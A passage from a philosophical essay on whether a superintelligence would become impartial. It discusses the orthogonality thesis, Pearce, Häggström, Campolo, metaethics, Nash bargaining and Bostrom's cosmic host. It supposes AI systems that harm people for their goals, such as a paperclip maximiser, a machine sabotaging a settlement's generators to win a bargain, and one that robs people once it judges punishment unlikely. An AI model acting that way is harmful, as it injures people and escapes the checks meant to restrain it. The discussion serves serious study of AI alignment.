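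In a comment under Pearce's essay, Gordon Worley doubts that a superintelligence would need to feel the pain it simulates. Humans understand others partly by reusing the machinery with which they understand themselves, but Worley sees no reason why a superintelligence must do the same. Pearce distinguishes understanding from prediction. He says one can know all the mechanics of a bat's echolocation without knowing what it is like for the bat. He may well be right that a machine that could only predict would be missing something, but it might not need the missing part to achieve its goals. A machine could also confine the feeling to one component and let another, which feels nothing, use the results to choose what to do.

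Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, focused on whether the feeling would motivate the machine. He thinks happiness seems desirable in itself because the mind mistakes a record of its own motivation for a property of happiness. A different mind could read that record accurately without being motivated by it. Similarly, a person can imagine being a spider that wants a fly, and even think it good for spiders to catch flies, without wanting a fly themselves.

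Pearce replied that heroin is said to bring bliss without desire, and that drugs can produce pleasure and desire separately by acting on different systems in the brain. This is a reasonable objection to treating happiness as nothing but motivation, but it also weakens his own case. If bliss can occur without any desire, perhaps a copy of someone's agony could occur without any desire to end it. Pearce holds that agony is disturbing by nature. If so, the copy will disturb whichever part of the machine has it, but the machine could delete the copy. It could also put up with the pain for the sake of something else, as Martin did at the dentist's. Pearce says only that the machine would not hurt anyone *wantonly*, which does not rule out hurting people for a purpose, such as proving theorems.

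Even a mind that shared everyone's feelings and responded to all of them would need a way to combine them. A perfect simulation of Jane includes her appetite and her indifference to the cow. The machine might weight all preferences by strength and add them up, put the worst-off first, or follow whichever preference was strongest at the moment. Pearce favours weighting by strength, so a human's preferences usually count for more than a mosquito's. He has accepted that if a shortage of paperclips caused a machine more anguish than humans can feel, the machine would be entitled to put its anguish first.

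The paperclips came from a standard example on the forum, a machine whose only goal is to make as many of them as possible. Pearce imagined a man conditioned to adore paperclips. If the man learned enough neuroscience, he would discover that their charm depended on his brain's pleasure circuits and would vanish if a drug blocked those circuits. Yudkowsky's machine, though, predicts how many paperclips each action will produce and performs the action with the highest number, without finding paperclips charming. Pearce later granted that if such a machine is possible, its intelligence probably would not change its goal, and he limited his prediction to minds that feel pleasure and pain.

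### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Pearce opposes what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the *orthogonality thesis*. This thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and it could be as odd as counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

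The orthogonality thesis is consistent with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but it doesn't depend on it. Bostrom points out that even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent could have a stronger desire that overrides them, or could plan brilliantly without ever acquiring them. Pearce would say that an agent without them was not fully intelligent, so the two disagree partly about what "intelligent" means. A reply under Pearce's essay concedes that a machine without any experiences could take over the world, but adds that a full-spectrum mind would see through the ordinary view of personal identity. This is the argument for open individualism again.

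We can test the thesis on a small scale by writing out two goals. Suppose two machines can both feel pain and have the same model of the world. For each action *a*, the model predicts the pain *p*ᵢ(*a*) that each subject *i* will suffer. Let *s* stand for "this agent". The first machine tries to minimise *p*ₛ(*a*), its own pain. The second tries to minimise Σ*p*ᵢ(*a*), the total pain of all subjects. Each machine has time either to repair a fault that causes it 1 unit of pain or to fetch the vet for the dog, which will otherwise suffer 3 units.

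| Action | This agent's pain | The dog's pain | What the first machine counts | What the second machine counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fetch the vet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first machine repairs itself and the second fetches the vet. Both goals are consistent, because each assigns every action a single number and the machine picks the action with the lowest. If we swapped the machines' goals, we wouldn't need to correct any of their predictions about pain, only their predictions about what the machines themselves would do. The only extra information the first machine needs is which subject in the model "this agent" refers to.

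Goals between these two are also consistent. Suppose a machine counts other subjects' pain at a fraction *w* of its own. It will fetch the vet if 3*w* is greater than 1, so if *w* is above one third. If it then learns that the claw hurts the dog twice as much as it had thought, the threshold falls to one sixth. This is the best case for Pearce, because a better understanding of pain can change what a mind does if it already cares a little about others. Most people do, and he may be right that many of them would stop ordering hamburgers if they felt what cows feel. But the discovery doesn't change *w*, so a machine whose *w* is zero still won't fetch the vet.

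Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a slightly narrower thesis. He excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use and goals about the agent's own intelligence, since a machine whose main goal was to be stupid would soon stop being intelligent. He argues that a critic who rules out any other goal must believe that no efficient program could pursue it, even if a civilisation spent a million years trying to build one. A critic who thinks that all superintelligences end up with the same few goals must also believe that designers who expected this and did everything they could to prevent it would fail. Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

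His most direct argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A simpler program could use the Oracle to find out how many theorems each plan would produce, then carry out the plan that produces the most. Together they would form a superintelligence whose goal is to produce theorems. The same Oracle could work with a program that minimises pain or one that maximises it. Pearce could object that an Oracle that felt our pain would refuse to help a torturer, but he would first have to show that becoming good at prediction gives a system that motive.

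Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely, but do not prove it, for machines people could build. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, so a particular way of building machines might still produce impartial ones most of the time.

### A machine that has to work out what it wants

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) describes one way this could happen. Suppose somebody tells a machine to make as many paperclips as it can. The instruction doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the people into clips. Nobody can answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out for itself what its goal is.

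If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen thinks the machine can avoid both results by seeking coherence, adjusting its beliefs and the details of its goal until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. He compares this to Scrooge, who seems to have learned something when he comes to prefer good cheer to money.

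Coherence also has to extend over time. Petersen borrows Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on *future* Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. A coherent planner needs to cooperate with its later selves. For software that can split and copy itself, there may be no fact about which later system is the same agent, so it must plan together with all its successors.

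By the same reasoning, the machine will see itself as a successor of its designers, whose purposes explain why anyone wanted paperclips. The designers got their aims partly from other people. Since Petersen finds no sharp line in this network, he concludes that the machine will try to make everyone's goals fit together, and he thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

His starting point has become more realistic since 2016, because developers now train systems on examples instead of writing out their goals. A machine trained this way has a good reason to find out what its designers meant. But it could do so without sharing their aims, as a translator can with an author. The machine's connection with its designers also doesn't extend to the dog, which neither designed it nor gave it goals. And a mind that finds no sharp line between its successors and strangers could become consistent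 by caring less about its successors.

Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Petersen also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

### Reflecting on paperclips

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligence could question its goal, however simple that goal was. They reasoned that if it outperforms humans in nearly every field, it should also outperform them in ethics, and so recognise that making paperclips does not justify a massacre. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers how a superintelligence might nevertheless keep its goal.

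He agrees that the machine could reflect on its goals, since humans can, and expects that it sometimes would. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because a machine's goal just is what it acts to achieve. But he doubts that reflection would lead it to adopt one. Like the theorem-proving machine, it would judge any new goal by the one it already has, and changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips.

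Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might promise a paperclip maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips if it starts caring about ecosystems, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would then change its goal to get more paperclips, not because it had made a moral discovery. Bostrom mentions another exception, an agent that already has the final goal of becoming compassionate.

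Müller and Cannon also discuss a superintelligence that plays the board game Go. They ask why it could work out that killing everyone would help it win, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that the machine can consider both thoughts. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the second thought is false. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine can accept the second thought and go on playing.

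This answer assumes that there is no objective sense of "bad" that would motivate the machine once the machine understood it, and Häggström admits that this makes his argument partly circular. For reflection to change the machine's goal, moral truths have to exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent has to be able to discover them, and discovering them has to make it act. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. The value step would also require the truths to be impartial, but one of the moral truths Sidgwick thought he had found by reflection was that he should not sacrifice his own happiness.

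### Two buttons

In an August 2025 forum post, Campolo, who writes about AI and ethics, argued that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally. Campolo's agent has pleasant and unpleasant experiences and can distinguish its own actions from what happens to it. It first learns that sound reasoning gets it more of what it wants, so it starts to act on its reasoning. It then notices that intense suffering seems to matter more than other things, and eventually that this doesn't depend on who is suffering.

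A thought experiment supports the last claim. Suppose you will suffer terribly unless you press a button. You have plenty of time, you feel no fear, and you press it because you conclude that pressing it is better. Now suppose that a stranger will suffer instead, and that you will feel neither guilt nor sympathy whatever you do. If you press the button again, you seem to have acted on reasoning both times, and a machine should be able to reason in the same way.

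But Martin would lose nothing by pressing the button. He could press it for the stranger and still refuse to give blood, because that would cause him 1 unit of suffering. In terms of the machines above, the experiment suggests that *w* is greater than zero, while the value step requires it to be 1. Campolo sets a fairly low standard for acting morally, mainly that the agent does nothing almost everyone would recognise as very bad. An agent could meet this standard and still count its own pain three times as much as anyone else's.

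The agent might also conclude that nothing matters. Campolo replies that if it has even a slight suspicion that suffering matters, it should act on that suspicion, because it loses nothing by doing so if nothing matters. But the agent might also suspect that only its own suffering matters, or that postage stamps do, and it would have to act differently on each suspicion. The argument therefore depends on Campolo's judgment that the moral possibility is the most plausible.

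One commenter imagined a machine that has a perfect model of reality, including any moral facts, and always produces the output that will lead to the most stamps. The commenter thought Campolo had assumed that an agent would choose its biases by asking what is moral, when it could use its existing biases to choose. Campolo answered that the argument applies to the stamp collector only if it is conscious, and that a conscious one would eventually ask whether stamps were worth collecting. Häggström's machine can also ask that question, but it would use the number of stamps to answer it.

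Campolo published two more posts on the subject in April 2026. *From nothing to important actions* describes how a creature that follows its strongest impulse could come to prefer acting on its best reasoning. But the post assumes that well-informed reasoners will agree that reducing suffering is among the things most worth doing, so it can't support that claim.

The other post, *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*, reports about 20 to 30 exchanges with language models. When Campolo asked them to reason without bias about what matters, models such as Google's Gemini 3 tended to name suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. When asked simply whether anything matters, they more often gave existentialist or nihilistic answers, and they would argue for nihilism at length on request.

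These models learned from human writing, so their agreement may only reflect what people have written about ethics, a possibility that Campolo discusses. One model's behaviour bears more directly on the dispute with Pearce. Its training had left it willing to explain how to build a bomb, yet it gave much the same answers about suffering as the others, so it could say what matters without acting on it. Campolo proposes using a model's conclusions about what matters to steer its later answers. If developers have to add that step, the model's reasoning alone does not make it act on its conclusions.

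### A machine with nothing to generalise from

Campolo's argument does not cover machines without consciousness. Pearce says such a machine could neither know nor care what it was doing to others, though it might still do them good. He has also said he expects superintelligence to come from our descendants editing their biology, not from computers. If he is right, his argument mostly concerns minds that will inherit our capacity for pain and probably some of our sympathy.

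Suppose a machine with no experiences is running in the vet's waiting room. Its row in Ruth's table would be empty, so it could not generalise from its own moment. It could still take the factual step by inferring from nerves and behaviour that there are twelve observer-moments in the room, just as physicists accept the existence of particles they have never seen. It would not know what any of those moments was like, and it might misjudge how a headache compares with a torn claw. Ruth has a milder form of this problem, since she has never been a dog. The probability step would not arise in its usual form, because the machine would have no observer-moment to treat as a random draw, but it could still be uncertain which of several identical computers it was running on.

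A superintelligence without experiences could also have the goal of minimising everyone's pain. It would count its own pain as zero and fetch the vet, so a mind doesn't need experiences to act impartially. But if it had Martin's goal of minimising "this agent's pain", it would have nothing to do, because that pain would be zero whatever happened.

For the same reason, Pearce's remedy would not work on it. He wants to rid minds of the impression that their own pains are special, but this machine has no pains to favour. If its only goal is to prove theorems, it already treats Ruth's headache and the dog's claw alike, because it gives no weight to either.

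## What follows if a capable mind can refuse

Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence with Martin's aims. It predicts exactly how much the dog's claw will hurt but still repairs its own fault instead of fetching the vet. If that isn't a mistake, we have to ask whether ethics can be objective, and what could lead such a mind to treat anyone else well.

### A coherent Caligula

Philosophers discuss the first question using a harder case than Martin's. In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to make other people suffer and has perfectly coherent aims. This Caligula has no false beliefs, knows how much his victims suffer, gets what he wants, and would still approve of himself after any amount of reflection.

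On Sharon Street's theory, Humean constructivism, Caligula is correct to think he has a reason to torture people, because his judgment would survive scrutiny in the light of the facts and his own other values. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) illustrates the theory with a judgment that would not survive. Laura thinks she has a reason to order bluefin tuna. She is mistaken, because she also thinks that nobody should eat endangered species and doesn't know that bluefin tuna is one.

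Most people feel that something has gone wrong here. Realists, who think that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, can say that Caligula has a decisive reason to stop and is failing to respond to it. The philosopher Julia Driver describes this view, known as reasons externalism, in *Reading Parfit* (Kirchin, 2017), a collection of essays on Parfit's later work. It holds that what we have reason to do has no necessary connection with what motivates us. If Mary believes she ought to kill a man for taking her parking space, her belief gives her no reason to do it. Likewise, Caligula's indifference doesn't remove his reason to spare his victims.

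Driver rejects Parfit's form of realism. She thinks that moral reasons depend on features of social creatures like us, such as our capacity for sympathy, and that comparing moral truths with mathematical ones does not explain the moral ones. She says that some mathematical truths are necessary, yet nothing explains why they hold. Parfit replies in *Responses* (2017) that we should expect explanations to run out when we reach the most fundamental truths. He argues that even if we can't explain why two and two make four, this doesn't cast serious doubt on it. He adds that he does not see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong.

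Street and Hopster defend the anti-realist in several ways. Real people are so rarely coherent that any actual torturer probably has other values that condemn what he does. The rest of us also have good reasons to stop Caligula, whether or not he has a reason to stop. Hopster also doubts that people ordinarily think a mind this strange must be morally mistaken. In experiments he cites, people who disagreed with someone from their own culture usually said one side had to be wrong. They were less likely to say so about someone from a very different culture, and less likely still about aliens.

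These answers work better for emperors than for machines. A human torturer may well have a conscience we could appeal to, but an engineer could give a machine a single simple goal and no other values that could conflict with it. Both the realist and the anti-realist would want to switch such a machine off. The anti-realist would have to accept that it is making no mistake, while the realist would say that it is mistaken but would not expect it to behave any differently.

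Constructivists have another difficulty with Martin, whose values are less tidy. Which of his values would survive scrutiny may depend on how he scrutinises them. Suppose that if he read a nurse's memoirs and then a treatise on prudence, he would decide to give blood, but if he read them in the opposite order, he would be surer than ever that he should refuse. Neither book contains a falsehood. Unless something in his present values favours one order, constructivism doesn't determine whether he has a reason to give blood.

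### Does a refusal count as evidence?

If externalism is true, a mind that ignores a moral reason threatens ethics no more than a mind that ignores a proof threatens mathematics. But coherent minds with different values strengthen Street's challenge about the origins of our moral beliefs. As Chappell explains in *Knowing What Matters*, there are many coherent moral outlooks, so it would be a "striking coincidence" if the one that natural causes gave us were anywhere near correct. Street compares the realist to someone whose only reason for insisting that she has won the New York Lottery is that she bought a ticket.

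Realists can object to the comparison. We know that each lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how the organisers draw the winner. No such draw determined the moral truth, so we have no similar reason to think that "pain is good" was ever as likely as "pain is bad". Parfit compares the demand for independent proof to a despot's order to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time. We couldn't obey, but that wouldn't mean the clock was wrong.

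This reply is effective against Caligula but gives less support to the value step. Many people are as sure that his cruelty is wrong as they are of anything. Far fewer are sure that Martin must count a stranger's pain exactly as he counts his own, and Parfit himself allowed people to give their own interests some priority. A realist could still believe that partiality is objectively permissible.

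All these arguments require only that a mind could refuse. An actual refusal might matter more, because it could be evidence about morality. If a superintelligence had studied every argument for impartiality and concluded that they all failed, we might have to treat it as at least a peer and, on Crisp's view of disagreement, suspend judgement. But a machine that says "Equal pains matter equally, and I don't care" does not disagree with the impartial philosopher about ethics. We would have to find out whether the machine rejects the conclusion or just doesn't act on it before we could learn anything about morality from its refusal.

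### Arguing with a mind that need not listen

Yudkowsky argues that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, an argument is one of its inputs, and how the system responds depends on how it works. For any mind that changes its goals after hearing an argument, we can describe another that hears the same argument and keeps its goals.

Suppose two programs are equally good at checking arguments. We give them an argument for weighing everyone's pain equally, and both report that the premises are plausible and the conclusion follows. One program has an instruction to revise its goals to fit any ethical conclusion it accepts. The other records the conclusion in a file on ethics and returns to proving theorems. If we gave it a further argument that one ought to act on one's ethical conclusions, it would record that conclusion too, without changing its goals.

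The same reasoning applies to arithmetic, since we can also describe a mind that hears a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 and doesn't believe it. So an argument's failure to persuade some possible mind is no objection to the argument. But in practice, almost any ambitious goal requires a mind to get its sums right. An engineer who couldn't add would build bridges that fell down, whereas the program with the file on ethics can build bridges as well as its twin can. If we select minds for capability, we will tend to get ones that accept arithmetic, but we have no similar reason to expect ones that act impartially.

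Developers may still succeed in making systems that respond to moral arguments as the first program does. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, they cannot rely on intelligence alone to make a system respond this way. Anyone who hopes that an AI will reason its way to benevolence is assuming that it already has some concern or disposition that its reasoning can start from.

Yudkowsky thinks "right" refers to a fixed standard, which includes things like whether children live and are happy. Morality isn't relative in his view, because this standard would stay the same even if we stopped caring about it. He illustrates this with imaginary aliens who eat their babies. If a computer translated one of their words as "moral", he would call that a mistranslation, because the aliens are talking about something else, not making a mistake about morality. Critics reply that this is still relativism,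 since we picked out this standard only because humans happen to care about it. Either way, the aliens could work out exactly what is right and have no interest in doing it. The same would be true of a superintelligence, so teaching it what is right would not be enough to make it act rightly.

### Ten units of electricity

A mind that can't be argued into impartiality may still find a deal worthwhile. Suppose a machine and a settlement of a thousand people can produce 10 units of electricity a day if they run a power station together. If they can't agree on how to share the electricity, each must rely on its own generators. A party's *fallback* is what it would get without a deal.

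The mathematician John Nash proposed that the two sides should choose the split for which the product of their gains over their fallbacks is greatest. If the machine receives *x* units and the fallbacks are *a* for the machine and *b* for the settlement, the product is

(*x* − *a*) × (10 − *x* − *b*).

It is greatest when each side gets its fallback plus half of what is left. The table compares a machine that could produce 2 units alone with one that could produce 6. The settlement could produce 2 in either case.

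| Machine's share, settlement's share | Product with fallbacks of 2 and 2 | Product with fallbacks of 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 3 × 3 = **9** | the machine refuses |
| 6, 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| 7, 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 1 = **1** |
| 7.5, 2.5 | 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 8, 2 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |

When the machine and the settlement would do equally well without a deal, they split the electricity 5 and 5. Once the machine has better generators of its own, it gets 7 and the settlement gets 3, even though neither side's needs have changed.

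The number of people in the settlement makes no difference either. Suppose each unit spares the machine one hour of discomfort, or spares each of the thousand people an hour of cold. If we measure the settlement's gains in hours, every product in the table is a thousand times larger, but the largest is still in the same row. Nash required that his solution not depend on the units each side uses to measure its own gains, so it can't take account of how much more one side would benefit than the other. The 7–3 split spares the machine 7 hours of discomfort and the people 3,000 hours of cold. Someone who had taken the value step, and who thought an hour of cold was as bad as an hour of discomfort, would give all 10 units to the settlement and spare its people 10,000 hours of cold.

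The deal still leaves both sides better off than no deal, but it also gives the machine a motive to sabotage the settlement's generators before the talks begin. Reducing the settlement's fallback from 2 to 0 would raise the machine's share from 7 to 8. The settlement could raise its own share from 3 to 3.5 by increasing its fallback to 3. People who have to live with a capable egoist would therefore be wise to protect whatever they would rely on if no deal were reached.

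The dog, which has nothing to trade, would get some warmth only if somebody in the settlement cared enough to share theirs.

### Somebody more powerful

The machine could take 7 units because it was the stronger party. It might be more careful if it thought that someone much stronger was watching. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that a superintelligence probably would be watched by a *cosmic host*, meaning whichever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate on the largest scale. They could be advanced alien civilisations, other superintelligences, a god, or the builders of a simulation in which we live. His reasons are that there are several independent ways for a host to exist, and that an infinite universe alone would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

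The members of a host might have developed norms for living together, as people do in clubs and among nations. They might also care about what happens in places they can't reach. Bostrom suggests that they could influence such places indirectly, by predicting how the minds there will act and adjusting what they do elsewhere in response. A mind beyond their reach now might also meet them later. He concludes that a new superintelligence could have a prudential reason to respect their norms, and that we have reason to design it to be a good "cosmic citizen" that cooperates and doesn't insist on its own way.

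A mind with Martin's aims could accept the prudential part of this argument. Suppose the machine would gain 6 units by robbing the settlement. It thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it is in a simulation run by someone who would punish it for the robbery. It would lose 500 units if punished. Its expected loss from the punishment is 0.02 × 500 = 10 units, which is more than the 6 it would gain, so it leaves the settlement alone.

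Now suppose it investigates and lowers the probability to 1 per cent. The expected loss is then 5, so it robs them. Bostrom acknowledges that some prudential reasons for respecting the norms depend on a kind of uncertainty that a better-informed mind may not have. He compares this to choosing behind a veil of ignorance, where self-interest and morality agree more closely than when people know their own situation. He also expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out what the norms require, but the same ability could help it work out when nobody was enforcing them.

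Indirect influence is more limited than it seems, because a distant host that can't reach a mind can reward or punish it only by doing something the mind cares about. If the machine wanted as many theorems as possible to be proved anywhere in the universe, a civilisation in another galaxy could offer to prove some. But if the machine cares only about its own discomfort, nothing that happens in another galaxy will matter to it.

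Even if a mind respected the norms, they might not be impartial. Bostrom lists several ways a host might share out influence, including one vote per person, one vote per joule of energy, and extra votes for the powerful. He thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. If influence depends on energy, the norms could resemble the 7–3 split on a larger scale.

The host's members may also have selfish aims. In Bostrom's example, every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself. A newcomer that also wanted high reward for itself would do them little good, because its "I" would refer to someone else. They would prefer a newcomer that wanted *them* to have high reward. So a host made up entirely of egoists could have a norm of selflessness for everyone who joins it, without giving any weight to Ruth's headache or the dog's claw.

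Bostrom offers moral reasons as well. A guest should follow the rules of the house, and if there are moral truths, the host has probably had a better chance to discover them than we have. But he notes that a superintelligence will act on such reasons only if it has moral motives, and a mind with Martin's aims has none.

### The same facts and different odds

How seriously the machine should take the threat of punishment depends on how likely it is to be in a simulation. Two reasoners can disagree about this even if they agree about everything that exists. Bostrom illustrates this with a case based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in its own branch of reality.

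Suppose a quantum coin toss produces two equally weighted branches, heads and tails. Ruth and Omar sit in the vet's waiting room in both. In the heads branch nobody ever simulates them, but in the tails branch somebody later runs 998 exact simulations of the room. Reality therefore contains a thousand of these rooms, of which 998 are simulated. Ruth and Omar know all this and accept the many-worlds interpretation. How confident should they be that their own room is simulated?

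Ruth counts rooms and says 99.8 per cent. Omar divides his confidence equally between the branches, then divides each half equally among the rooms in that branch, and gets ½ × 998/999, or just under 50 per cent. If the coin had been an ordinary one, with only one result, and neither of them used the self-indication assumption, both would have given Omar's answer. He doesn't see why he should change it just because both results occur. Ruth replies that in this case all thousand rooms exist, and nearly all of them are simulated.

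Betting doesn't settle the matter, because Ruth and Omar each have the better policy by their own way of adding up. Suppose someone in every room offers a ticket that costs 75p and pays £1 if the room is simulated. Ruth buys it in every room, winning 25p in 998 of them and losing 75p in two, for a total gain of £248. Omar compares the branches instead. Ruth's average result is a loss of 75p in the heads branch and a gain of about 25p in the tails branch, so if the branches count equally, she loses about 25p on average.

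Elga's principle of Indifference favours Ruth if the two branches are parts of one possible world, because the people in all thousand rooms have exactly the same experiences. Omar would then be wrong in the way that Dr Evil was wrong to be certain that he was not the duplicate. But Omar can reject the principle, as Dr Evil could, without contradicting himself or disputing any fact about what exists. He could also reply that he objects to treating weighted branches like rooms in a building in the first place. Neither Ruth nor Omar can therefore prove that the other is mistaken.

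The disagreement matters much less if Ruth and Omar are impartial. Suppose each wants only to reduce the total pain in all the rooms, and knows that whatever they decide here they will also decide in the other 999. Fetching the vet will then spare a thousand dogs, whichever room they are in. Bostrom similarly thinks the many-worlds interpretation may have no immediate practical implications from a purely impersonal point of view. But a machine that fears punishment wants to know whether the punishment will happen to *it*, so it has to choose between Ruth's odds and Omar's.
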